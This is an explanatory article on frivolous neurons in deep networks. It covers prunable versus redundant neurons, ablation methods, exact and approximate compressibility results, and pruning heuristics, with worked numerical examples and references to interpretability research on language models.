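# Frivolous neurons in deep networks: prunable and redundant neurons, how they are detected, and why they are hard to measure

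## What is a frivolous neuron, and why does it matter for interpretability?

An artificial neural network consists of many small units, or neurons, each of which turns a list of numbers into a single number. Training sets the strengths of the connections between neurons, called weights, and usually leaves the network with more neurons than it needs. A neuron is frivolous if a narrower network without it could compute nearly the same function on the same data. A neuron is prunable if deleting it, with no other changes, leaves the network's outputs nearly the same. A neuron is redundant if its output is nearly a weighted sum of the outputs of other neurons in its layer, so that an engineer can delete it and compensate by adjusting the next layer's weights.

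Frivolous neurons matter for interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts to explain what it computes. A standard experiment is to switch off one neuron and see how the output changes. If the output stays the same, the experiment alone can't show whether the neuron was doing nothing or doing something that other neurons also do.

### Layers, neurons and activations

A network arranges its neurons in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers x₁, …, xₖ that the previous layer put out, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ:

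a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + b)

A common choice for φ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a function like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum. The result a is the neuron's activation on that input. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Each neuron in the next layer multiplies a by its own weight. These weights are the first neuron's outgoing weights, and in a simple layered network the neuron can affect the output only through them. A highly active neuron can therefore have almost no effect if its outgoing weights are close to zero. The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it.

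Neurons are harder to count in image classifiers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights (a filter) slides across the image and produces one number at each position. These numbers form a grid called a feature map. Either the whole map or each position in it can be treated as a neuron, so a layer with 96 filters that each produce a 32-by-32 map has either 96 neurons or 98,304. Research on frivolous neurons uses both conventions, sometimes in a single paper.

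The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token. Attention blocks move information between token positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, also called feed-forward blocks, work on each position separately. An MLP block multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that expands it, applies a nonlinearity, multiplies by another matrix that shrinks the result to the original size, and adds that result to the token's vector. The MLP neurons are the entries of the expanded vector after the nonlinearity. In many recent models, including Llama, each neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which has first gone through the nonlinearity.

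A model built like GPT-2 small has twelve layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 3,072 neurons per MLP block, for a total of 36,864 MLP neurons (Oskin, 2026, *Through the Looking Glass*). Each neuron has one row of the expanding matrix, which determines what activates it, and one column of the shrinking matrix, which holds its outgoing weights. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in larger models, with two to four billion parameters.

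### Ablation and its replacement values

Ablating a neuron, or switching it off, means replacing its activation with a value the experimenter chooses and then running the rest of the network. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different input.

Suppose a neuron has activations 4, 1, 5 and 2 on a dataset of four inputs, so that its average is 3. Its outgoing weight to an output is 2, and on the first input everything else in the network contributes 5. The output there is 5 + 2 × 4 = 13. Ablating the neuron on that input gives three different answers:

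| Replacement | Value used | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 5 | −8 |
| Mean | 3 | 11 | −2 |
| Resample, from the second input | 1 | 7 | −6 |

If the borrowed value had come from the third input, the output would have risen to 15, which is why researchers repeat resampling over many draws. For a neuron whose activation is 3 on every input, zero ablation changes the output by 6, while the other two methods don't change it at all.

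*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the dataset and preserve whatever is constant. Zero ablation removes the constant information too, but zero is an arbitrary value. A neuron whose output is normally near 3 may never output 0, so setting it to 0 can put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares six variants of ablation, including one that searches for the constant replacement value that damages the model least.

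How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, at 0.766 in Gemma and at 0.541 in GPT-2. This is largely because mean ablation used one average taken over all units. In the models with high correlations, that average was within about a thousandth of zero, so the two interventions were nearly the same. GPT-2's averages often lie well away from zero. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the replacement value is unimportant in general, particularly for neurons whose own averages are large.

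### Where the term comes from

Casper, Boix and colleagues introduced the term in *Frivolous Units* (preprint December 2019, published at AAAI 2021), where "unit" means the same as "neuron". They wanted to know why making a network wider doesn't worsen overfitting and reduce accuracy, even though networks often have several orders of magnitude more parameters than training examples, which is enough capacity to memorise the training data. They trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter of the standard size to four times it, and accuracy on unseen images held steady or improved as width grew.

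Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis was already a partial answer. It holds that a network's crucial computations happen in a small subnetwork whose random starting weights happened to suit the task, and that a wider network is more likely to contain one. But it does not explain why the rest of the network does no harm. Casper and colleagues proposed that many of the units added in a wider network are unnecessary to the function it learns, and they found that such units usually make up a larger share of the network as it widens.

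They asked whether a thinner network could compute nearly the same function as the wide one, which is a stricter standard than equal accuracy. For a classifier, it means giving the same labels to the same images, including the wrong labels. Two classifiers that each score 90 percent can disagree on up to a fifth of the images, so matching scores would not have shown that the networks' functions were nearly the same.

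*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, made the link to interpretability explicit. (Casper is an author of both papers.) It sorts methods for studying the inside of networks by the part each one explains, and lists hazards for each part. The two hazards for individual neurons are polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, and frivolous neurons, whose contribution may be "meaningless or difficult to detect" with methods such as perturbation.

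Prunable and redundant neurons cause different problems for interpretability. Many methods characterise a neuron by the inputs that excite it most, and they produce a description whether or not anything downstream uses the neuron's activation. A researcher could collect a convincing set of dog pictures for a neuron that has no influence on whether the network answers "dog". Perturbation methods can miss a neuron that does carry relevant information. Räuker and colleagues give the example of a neuron that "robustly and uniquely" detects dogs, so ablating it should make dog classification worse. That prediction depends heavily on the neuron being unique. If other neurons hold the same information, the classifier may still recognise dogs, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the ablated neuron had nothing to do with them.

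The survey lists frivolous weights as a separate hazard from frivolous neurons, though the two are easy to confuse. A layer of 100 neurons feeding another layer of 100 has 10,000 weights between them. Deleting nine in ten of these at random still leaves each neuron with about ten outgoing weights, so the network loses no neurons. Engineers have cut the number of weights in some networks by almost a factor of 100 with little or no loss of performance, but that is little evidence of how many neurons the network could spare. Weight pruning also commonly selects weights by size, without checking how the network behaves on data, whereas whether a neuron is frivolous depends on the data.

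### Why single neurons are in use again

For several years, many interpretability researchers thought the neuron was the wrong unit for studying language models, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things and one concept may be spread over many neurons. They turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" drawn from a much larger set. These features are often easier to name, but the autoencoder has to be trained, and it only approximates the original activations, leaving an error term that nobody can interpret.

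*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) showed that neurons can do as well. Its main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and the score m measures how strongly it prefers the correct verb form ("are") to the wrong one ("is"). The aim is to find a circuit, a small set of components responsible for the behaviour.

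They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the score, which is the difference in a neuron's activation between the singular and plural versions of the sentence, multiplied by the score's sensitivity to that activation. They took the top-ranked neurons as the circuit, using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types, and tested it on 40 held-out pairs by mean ablation.

Two measures grade the outcome. Faithfulness is the share of the model's score that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Completeness is the share that survives when the circuit itself is ablated, and a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0. Both take as their zero point the score with all candidate components ablated, m(∅):

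faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(∅)] / [m(full model) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(all but the circuit) − m(∅)] / [m(full model) − m(∅)]

Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect values on both with about 200 MLP neurons, matching sparse-autoencoder features. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons. Two changes in method explain the result. First, they used the neurons in the middle of the MLP block, whereas earlier comparisons had used the block's output, after the shrinking matrix. This made circuits about a hundred times smaller. They hypothesize that the nonlinearity gives individual neurons a significance that individual entries of the output vector lack, because it acts on each neuron's number separately. Second, they used a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, which closed the remaining gap.

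They also found single neurons with a visible role. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of cases. For the Dallas question, they grouped 23 neurons into six clusters by apparent meaning. Rescaling a cluster changed the model's top answer for every cluster except the one for the concept "state". The neurons in that cluster may contribute little, or other neurons may carry the same information, and rescaling them does not show which.

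Work on larger models supports the same conclusion. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They identified the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons that mattered most for one task and replaced their activations with those from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain (such as language or physical reasoning), compared with 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

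A neuron outside a circuit is not necessarily frivolous. A circuit covers one task, but a neuron is frivolous only if the network could do without it across the whole range of its data. For example, a neuron that plays no part in verb agreement may be essential for arithmetic.

But claims about small neuron circuits do depend on measuring single neurons correctly, because each neuron is selected by its own score. The joint tests catch some mistakes. If the circuit left out a group of neurons able to do the same job, ablating the circuit would leave the behaviour partly intact, and completeness would be well above 0. Faithfulness doesn't detect neurons that do nothing, because a circuit scores equally well with or without them. Neither measure shows what any particular neuron in the circuit contributes.

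Changing only the scoring rule can greatly change how many components (MLP neurons and their counterparts in attention) a prediction seems to depend on. Across eighteen models, Oskin found that a single prediction seems to depend on 3,000 to 200,000 components if one adds up contributions by absolute size. Much of that total consists of positive and negative contributions that cancel, and the count drops to dozens if one measures against the net total instead.

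Methods designed to measure the same quantity also identify different neurons as important. Li and Subramani ran two attribution methods, including the one that had worked best for Arora and colleagues, on six tasks in five models. Only about 16 percent of the neurons that either method selected for a task were selected by both. Duplicate neurons could explain this small overlap, since each method could credit a different copy, but so could ordinary noise in the scores.

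## How does a prunable neuron differ from a redundant one?

An engineer can simply delete a prunable neuron, but removing a redundant one also means changing the next layer's weights. A neuron can be prunable, redundant, both or neither, because redundancy depends only on the activations within a layer, while prunability depends on how later layers use the neuron's activation.

### The two definitions

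Casper and colleagues compare a wide network W with a narrow network N of the same architecture. The networks compute the functions f_W and f_N, from inputs to labels. When N is a copy of W with some neurons removed and the remaining weights unchanged, the removed neurons are prunable if f_W ≈ f_N across the data.

The sign ≈ means that the two networks give the same label to nearly all inputs, which is a stricter test than equal accuracy. The networks have to agree only on the data in question, so a neuron that responds only to snow-covered road signs is prunable on summer photographs, but perhaps not on a dataset that includes winter ones.

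A neuron may be prunable because it is rarely active, its outgoing weights are close to zero, or later layers discard its output.

Neurons that are prunable one at a time may not be prunable together. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" or "cat", whichever has the higher score. The cat score is 2, and the dog score comes from two neurons that each add 3. Deleting either neuron lowers the dog score to 3 and the answer stays "dog", but deleting both lowers it to 0 and the answer becomes "cat".

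Two neurons can also be removable together when neither is removable alone. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe two neurons whose effects cancel at the output. Each has a strong effect alone, so a pruning method that scores neurons one at a time keeps both, although the pair contributes nothing. Reed and Marks also warn that once a method has removed one neuron, the scores it computed for the others may no longer be valid.

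To identify redundant neurons, Casper and colleagues use the activation matrix, which has one row per input and one column per neuron. They take the largest set of neurons whose columns are linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The remaining neurons are redundant. The size of the independent set is the rank of the matrix, so if a layer has 100 neurons and its matrix has rank 60, 40 of the neurons are redundant.

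The rank settles how many neurons can go, but not which. Suppose a₃ = a₁ + a₂ on every input, and the three neurons have outgoing weights 2, 1 and 3. The next layer receives

2a₁ + a₂ + 3a₃ = 5a₁ + 4a₂

so an engineer can remove neuron 3 and change the other two weights to 5 and 4. But a₁ = a₃ − a₂ is equally true, so the engineer could instead remove neuron 1 and use weights of −1 on neuron 2 and 5 on neuron 3. Each of the three neurons is a weighted sum of the other two, yet only one of them can go.

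### Three networks built by hand

Casper and colleagues construct three wide networks from one narrow network to show that prunable and redundant neurons can appear together or separately. A neuron in the narrow network's last hidden layer, with activation u and outgoing weight θ, contributes θu to the output. Each construction replaces it with two neurons that together contribute θu. Doing the same for every neuron in the layer, and then for the earlier layers in turn, gives a network twice as wide that computes the same function.

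A neuron can be both prunable and redundant. If two neurons have activations [u, u] and outgoing weights [θ, 0], the second is prunable because its outgoing weight is zero, and redundant because its activation equals the first's.

**Prunable only.** The activations are [u, v] and the weights are again [θ, 0], but v is orthogonal to u, meaning that the products of the two activations on each input sum to zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so with ReLU the two neurons are never active on the same input. The first neuron can't replace the second, so the second is not redundant, but it is still prunable because its weight is zero.

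**Redundant only.** The activations are [u, u] and the weights are ½[θ + b, θ − b], where b is a large number. The b terms cancel in the sum:

½(θ + b)u + ½(θ − b)u = θu

With θ = 1, u = 1 and b = 9, the weights are 5 and −4, and the output is 5 − 4 = 1. Neither copy is prunable, because deleting the first lowers the output by 5 and deleting the second raises it by 4.

| Activations | Weights (θ = 1, b = 9) | Output (u = 1) | Change if the first neuron goes | Change if the second goes |
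|---|---|---|---|---|
| [u, u] | 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| [u, v] | 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| [u, u] | 5, −4 | 1 | −5 | +4 |

Refactoring removes a neuron from the last pair without changing the output. Both copies always have the same activation, so the next layer can use one copy with weight 5 + (−4) = 1. This restores the narrow network's single neuron. Deleting both copies without refactoring would change the output by only −1, a smaller change than deleting either copy alone would cause.

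The network computes the same function for every value of b. Setting b = 1 gives weights of 1 and 0, as in the first construction. Setting b = 0 gives two weights of a half, and b = 99 gives 50 and −49. The apparent importance of a duplicate neuron, judged by deleting it, can therefore take almost any value, depending on b.

### Near-duplicates in trained networks

*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether training leads small networks to pairs like these. It started from a result by Fukumizu and Amari (2000). Once training has brought the gradient of a network's error to zero, splitting one neuron with outgoing weight θ into two copies with outgoing weights γθ and (1 − γ)θ leaves the gradient at zero for any value of γ. For example, if θ = 1 and γ = 5, the copies have weights 5 and −4.

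A network with a zero gradient can still be unstable, since a small change to its weights may start them moving again. Martinelli and colleagues trained networks of one to five hidden neurons, without biases (the constants each neuron adds to its weighted sum), to fit a function of two variables. Depending on the network's size, between 10 and 30 percent of runs ended with exact duplicates. In the solution they examined closely, the duplicates were stable only for γ between 0 and 1, where both copies have outgoing weights of the same sign, so weights like 5 and −4 would not have been stable there. When the neurons had biases, nearly all the stable duplicates disappeared.

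Networks with biases often developed something close to the redundant-only construction instead. During training, the incoming weights of two neurons became more alike, while their outgoing weights grew in opposite directions. The error kept falling, but so slowly that training seemed to have finished. Martinelli and colleagues call these paths "channels to infinity" because the outgoing weights appear to keep growing without settling at finite values.

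The two neurons are not spare copies of each other. Let w₁ and w₂ be their incoming weights, w the average of the two, and ε half the distance between them. Let Δ be the direction from w₂ to w₁, scaled to length 1. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the outgoing weights, with sum c. Finally, let σ be the nonlinearity and σ′ its slope. As ε shrinks towards zero while a = ε(θ₁ − θ₂) stays fixed,

θ₁σ(w₁·x) + θ₂σ(w₂·x) → cσ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x)

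Merging the pair into one neuron of weight c keeps the first term on the right and drops the second. The second term comes from the small difference between the neurons, which their large opposite weights magnify. This term is a gated linear unit, a weighted sum of the inputs multiplied by a gate. For softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, the gate lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose two softplus neurons have activations of 0.744 and 0.644 on some input, and outgoing weights of 5 and −4. Together they contribute 3.72 − 2.576 = 1.144. Merging them by keeping only the first neuron and giving it the summed weight of 1 yields 0.744, which is 0.4 too low. If the activations were ten times closer together, the weights in such a channel would be about ten times further apart, at 45.5 and −44.5. The error would be 44.5 × 0.01, or about 0.445, so the merge would be no safer even though the neurons are more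 alike.

A redundant neuron has nearly the same activation as another neuron, and how close the two must be depends on the outgoing weight. The error from removing one is the mismatch in activation multiplied by its outgoing weight. A mismatch of 0.01 is trivial if that weight is 1 but may be serious if it is 45. A test that compares only activations can therefore classify a pair as redundant when both neurons are necessary.

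Martinelli and colleagues found channels with every dataset they tried, and more of them when the target function was rougher. In networks with three hidden layers, channels formed in any layer, sometimes in several at once. Networks that ended in channels fitted their data about as well as networks that settled at ordinary solutions. All of these were small networks fitting numerical functions. The group expects channels in transformers and convolutional networks too, but had not measured how common they are there. In practice, either a finite step size in training or a penalty on large weights stops the growth of the outgoing weights partway along the channel.

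### Removal that is exact for every input

A stricter standard is to require that the smaller network give exactly the same output on every possible input. Mathematicians have a complete answer for one simple kind of network. It has a single hidden layer of h neurons, and its nonlinearity is tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With one input x, the output is

f(x) = d + θ₁tanh(w₁x + c₁) + … + θₕtanh(wₕx + cₕ)

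where wᵢ is a neuron's incoming weight, cᵢ its bias, θᵢ its outgoing weight and d the output's own bias. Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network with fewer neurons can compute the same function if and only if at least one of four conditions holds.

| Condition | Exact removal | Kind of neuron |
|---|---|---|
| θᵢ = 0 | Delete neuron i | Prunable |
| wᵢ = 0 | Delete neuron i and add θᵢtanh(cᵢ) to d | Constant |
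| wᵢ = wⱼ and cᵢ = cⱼ | Merge i into j, with weight θⱼ + θᵢ | Redundant |
| wᵢ = −wⱼ and cᵢ = −cⱼ | Merge i into j, with weight θⱼ − θᵢ | Redundant |

The last row works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the two neurons always have opposite activations.

Constant neurons don't fit neatly into either the prunable or the redundant category. Deleting one shifts the output by a fixed amount, so it is prunable only if that amount is negligible. It counts as redundant if one treats the next layer's bias as the outgoing weight of an extra neuron whose activation is always 1.

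Sussmann's result also means that, over all inputs, a tanh neuron can exactly equal a weighted sum of other neurons only if it is constant or matches one of them up to sign. On a finite dataset, neurons can be redundant simply because there are too few inputs. The rank of the activation matrix can't exceed the number of inputs, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has at least 500 redundant ones on a dataset of 500 inputs, whatever the network has learned. The weighted sums that reproduce those neurons on the dataset may not match them on a new input.

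Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, uses the four conditions to compute what he calls the rank of a parameter. Here "parameter" means the network's full list of weights and biases, and its rank is the smallest number of hidden neurons that can compute the same function. (This is a different quantity from the rank of an activation matrix, which depends on the data.) The algorithm has three stages:

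1. Remove every neuron whose incoming weight is zero, adding its constant contribution to the output bias.
2. Flip signs where necessary so that every incoming weight is positive, then group the neurons that have the same incoming weight and bias. Add up the outgoing weights in each group.
3. Discard each group whose total is zero, and count the groups that remain.

Consider a network with six neurons:

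| Neuron | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −7 |

Neuron 4 is constant, so the first stage adds 2tanh(1), about 1.52, to the output bias. Flipping the signs of neuron 3 gives it an incoming weight of 2, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of −3, so it merges with neurons 1 and 2. Their outgoing weights sum to 5 − 4 − 3 = −2. The outgoing weights of neurons 5 and 6 sum to zero, so both neurons disappear. One neuron remains and the rank is 1, although deleting any one of the original six would have changed the output. The check for zero weights has to come after the merging, because neither neuron 5 nor neuron 6 has a zero weight before it.

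The slowest part is the grouping, which a computer can do by sorting, so the running time grows in proportion to h log h. This is only slightly faster than the growth in the number of neurons, h.

Exactly compressible networks are extremely rare among all possible networks. If the weights were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of two neurons matching exactly would be zero. But training doesn't draw weights at random, so we can't infer from this how often it ends up at or near such a network.

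Redundancy also gives the weights more freedom. In an incompressible tanh network, the only ways to change the weights without changing the function are to swap neurons or to flip the signs of all of a neuron's weights and its bias. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, proved that if two compressible networks have the same width and compute the same function, a path of straight segments connects their weights without changing the function. If half the neurons or fewer would be enough to compute the function, the path needs at most seven segments. The duplicates with outgoing weights 5 and −4 lie on the same path as those with weights 1 and 0, so you can learn little about the function from the individual outgoing weights of duplicates.

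### ReLU and deeper networks

ReLU allows kinds of redundancy that tanh does not. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so two ReLU neurons facing in opposite directions can together reproduce their input. This leads to dependences among larger groups, such as

ReLU(1 − x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 1

for every x. At x = −2, for example, the left side is 3 and the right side is 0 − 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. No two of these four neurons are multiples of each other, but the next layer can do without any one of them by adjusting its other weights and its bias. A search for matching pairs would miss this. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for removing neurons from ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

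With more layers, testing whether a neuron is exactly removable means comparing the whole network with and without it. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows that if two ReLU networks compute different functions, a short certificate can prove it. The certificate lists which neurons are active and which are at zero on some input where the networks differ, and which output differs there. Given this list, both networks reduce to linear equations, and a computer can quickly check whether any input satisfies them. Finding the right list is hard because n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity. Proving that a neuron is removable means showing that none of these patterns contains an input on which removing it changes the output.

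### Networks close to a compressible one

A trained network is unlikely to satisfy Sussmann's conditions exactly, but it may come close. Farrugia-Roberts defines the proximate rank of a network as the lowest rank that can be reached by changing each weight and bias by at most a small amount ε. A low proximate rank means a more compressible network lies nearby.

A fast method finds an upper limit on the proximate rank. It treats incoming weights within ε of zero as zero. It goes through the neurons in order, adding each one to an existing group if its incoming weights and bias are within ε of those of the group's first member, and otherwise starting a new group. Finally, it discards groups whose outgoing weights nearly cancel.

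This method can overestimate the number of groups. Suppose ε is 0.1, and two neurons have the same bias and incoming weights of 1.0 and 1.2. The weights are 0.2 apart, so the method puts the neurons in separate groups. But the weights could each change by 0.1 to reach 1.1, and then the neurons would merge.

Finding the best grouping is a geometric problem. Each neuron is a point on a plane, with its incoming weight and bias as coordinates. A group of neurons can merge if all of its points fit in a square with sides of 2ε, so the task is to cover the points with as few squares as possible. Farrugia-Roberts shows how to turn a logical formula into a set of points that a given number of squares can cover if and only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. He then converts the points into a network, shifting the coordinates away from zero so that merging neurons is the only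 way to reduce the network's rank.

Deciding whether the proximate rank is at most a given number is therefore NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed grouping, but no algorithm can quickly solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The outgoing weights add a second difficulty, because groups whose weights nearly cancel can disappear altogether. A separate proof uses this to encode subset sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target.

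These proofs concern the worst case. Farrugia-Roberts points out that they rely on contrived networks and that simple methods often do well on other NP-complete problems, such as clustering data points. An inexact upper limit is also useful, because if the fast method finds a low limit, the network must be close to a compressible one.

How much this reveals about frivolous neurons is less certain. Two networks can compute nearly the same function with very different weights, so a compressible network may have a high proximate rank. A low proximate rank guarantees a similar function only if ε is so small that changes of that size barely affect the output, even after the outgoing weights multiply them. In the channels that Martinelli and colleagues found, a tiny change to the incoming weights lets two neurons merge but can noticeably alter the output. Nobody has established how often trained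 networks have a low proximate rank, though Farrugia-Roberts notes that the removals Casper and colleagues describe closely resemble Sussmann's.

The problem is also hard if the smaller network can have any weights. Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved this for finding the smallest number of hidden neurons that can approximate a target function to within a given error. Lee turns a logical formula into a target function with d inputs. If nothing satisfies the formula, a network with no hidden neurons is accurate enough, and otherwise the network needs at least d + 2. It is therefore hard in general even to tell whether a function needs no hidden neurons or at least d + 2. But Lee measures error over all possible inputs, while a frivolous neuron only has to be dispensable on the data.

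### Early work on noncontributing units

Engineers were removing such neurons before Sussmann's proof. In papers from 1988 and 1991, Sietsma and Dow described a procedure in which the designer inspects a trained network for "noncontributing units". If a unit has the same output on every training pattern, the designer removes it and, if necessary, adjusts the thresholds in the next layer. If several units have identical or opposite outputs, the designer combines them into one and adds their outgoing weights, allowing for sign.

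These are three of Sussmann's four cases, applied to training data instead of all inputs. Sietsma and Dow treated units that carry no information separately from units that repeat one another. But they did not distinguish, as Casper and colleagues do, between neurons that can be removed without other changes and neurons whose removal requires new weights. They looked for matching units, not for units that are weighted sums of several others, and left the designer to judge how close a match had to be. Levin, Leen and Moody later worked with weighted sums. They found the main directions in which a layer's activations vary, and dropped those that made no difference to the error on separate validation data. This simplified the weights without removing any neurons.

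Sietsma and Dow also had a second stage, for units that are neither constant nor copies. In one example, a layer of three on-off units responds to four training patterns. Two units are enough to tell four patterns apart, so the third can go. Suppose the units' outputs on the four patterns are

p = 0, 0, 1, 1

q = 0, 1, 0, 1

r = 0, 1, 1, 0

Here r is 1 exactly when p and q differ. Together, p and q determine r, but no weighted sum of them equals r on all four patterns, so r is not redundant in Casper and colleagues' sense. Replacing r may take an extra layer of neurons, which Sietsma and Dow allowed for. Their procedure tended to turn short, wide networks into longer, narrower ones.

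### A wide network with no frivolous neurons

A wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one without having any frivolous neurons. Casper and colleagues give an example based on parity, which is whether a string of binary digits has an odd or even number of ones. Each input has N + 1 digits. The label equals the first digit, which is 1 when the other N digits contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A network can read the first digit directly with one hidden neuron, or it can ignore that digit and compute the parity of the rest with 2ᴺ hidden neurons that each detect one pattern.

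With N = 3, the wide network has eight detectors. Each has an activation of 1 on its own pattern and 0 on the other seven. Let the outgoing weight be +1 for odd patterns and −1 for even ones. Deleting a detector changes the output from +1 or −1 to 0 on its pattern, so no detector is prunable. No detector is a weighted sum of the others either, since all the others are at zero when it is active. (The eight activations always add up to 1, so the next layer's bias could replace one detector, but only one.)

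The narrow network does the same job with one neuron instead of eight, but it uses a different digit of the input. Deleting or refactoring neurons in the hidden layer can't turn one network into the other. Reed and Marks make the general point that pruning may be unable to convert a large network's internal representation into a small network's.

Casper and colleagues include the example to show that a wide network can match a narrow one without containing frivolous neurons. Their main finding, that frivolous neurons increase with width, is therefore a result about training, since width alone doesn't guarantee it. They add that a wide network could also limit its complexity by keeping many individual weights near zero while still using every neuron.

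The parity example depends on a strict standard of agreement. With N = 10 there are 1,024 detectors, and deleting 100 of them affects fewer than a tenth of the possible patterns. If the standard allowed a tenth of the outputs to change, those 100 neurons would count as prunable.

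## How are prunable neurons found?

Neurons that can each be pruned alone may not be prunable together, so the only sure way to find the largest prunable set is to test sets of neurons. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible sets, which is about a billion for 30 neurons and a 925-digit number for the 3,072 neurons in one MLP block of a model like GPT-2 small. Casper and colleagues note that finding the largest set whose removal leaves a given share of labels unchanged is NP-hard, so a fast method that always works is unlikely to exist. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, make the same point about finding groups of neurons by ablation, and warn that the usual workarounds, such as removing one neuron at a time or clustering similar neurons first, can miss the best set.

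Researchers either estimate how many neurons a network can spare on average, or score each neuron and delete those with the lowest scores.

### The random-ablation curve

Casper and colleagues estimated the average. For each network, they took these steps:

1. Ablate a random fraction of the units, all at once, and record the share of test images that keep the label the intact network gave them.
2. Repeat with other fractions, which gives a curve of unchanged labels against units ablated.
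3. Estimate from the curve the fraction at which 20 percent of the labels have changed.
4. Do this three times with different random units, and keep the largest result.
5. Divide the number of units by the total in the version of the network that is four times the standard width.

Suppose one run gives these results:

| Units ablated | Labels unchanged |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 20% | 91% |
| 30% | 83% |
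| 40% | 71% |

The curve passes 80 percent somewhere between the last two rows. It falls 12 points over that stretch and has to fall 3 to reach 80, so linear interpolation gives

30 + 10 × 3/12 = 32.5 percent

In a network of 1,000 units, that is 325 units. If the other two runs give 310 and 332, the result is 332, the largest of the three. Dividing this by 4,000, the number of units in the version four times as wide, gives a normalised figure of 0.083. Using the same divisor at every width makes the widths easy to compare, but this network can lose about a third of its own units, which is much more than 0.083 suggests.

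The method gives an average for a network or a layer. It doesn't identify which neurons are prunable, because a neuron may be in the random set in one run and not in the next.

The average number of neurons removed by random deletion can also be far below the size of the largest removable set. Suppose 60 of a layer's 100 neurons have outgoing weights of zero, and the labels change too much once five of the other 40 are gone. About 40% of randomly deleted neurons come from those 40, so random deletion reaches the limit after about 12 neurons, although removing all 60 idle neurons wouldn't change the network's output. Keeping the best of three runs barely narrows such a gap.

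In convolutional layers, Casper and colleagues counted each position in a feature map as a separate unit. Ablating a random tenth of the positions leaves about nine tenths of every map in place, and neighbouring positions often hold similar information. An engineer also couldn't prune them individually, since one filter produces the whole map. For these layers, a high result means that the network tolerates gaps in its feature maps, which is weaker evidence of prunable neurons than tolerating the loss of whole filters would be.

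### Scoring neurons one at a time

To decide which neurons to delete, engineers need a score for each one. The most direct score is the accuracy lost when the neuron goes:

sᵢ = accuracy(full network) − accuracy(network without neuron i)

Testing neurons by removing them one at a time takes a separate run over the test data for each neuron, and an average over all the data can hide severe damage to particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) studied AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units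 in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Weight size is much cheaper, because it needs no data. One version adds up the absolute values of a neuron's incoming weights:

sᵢ = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₖ|

But a ReLU neuron's score can change even when the function the network computes does not. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes the score ten times higher but leaves the network's output unchanged.

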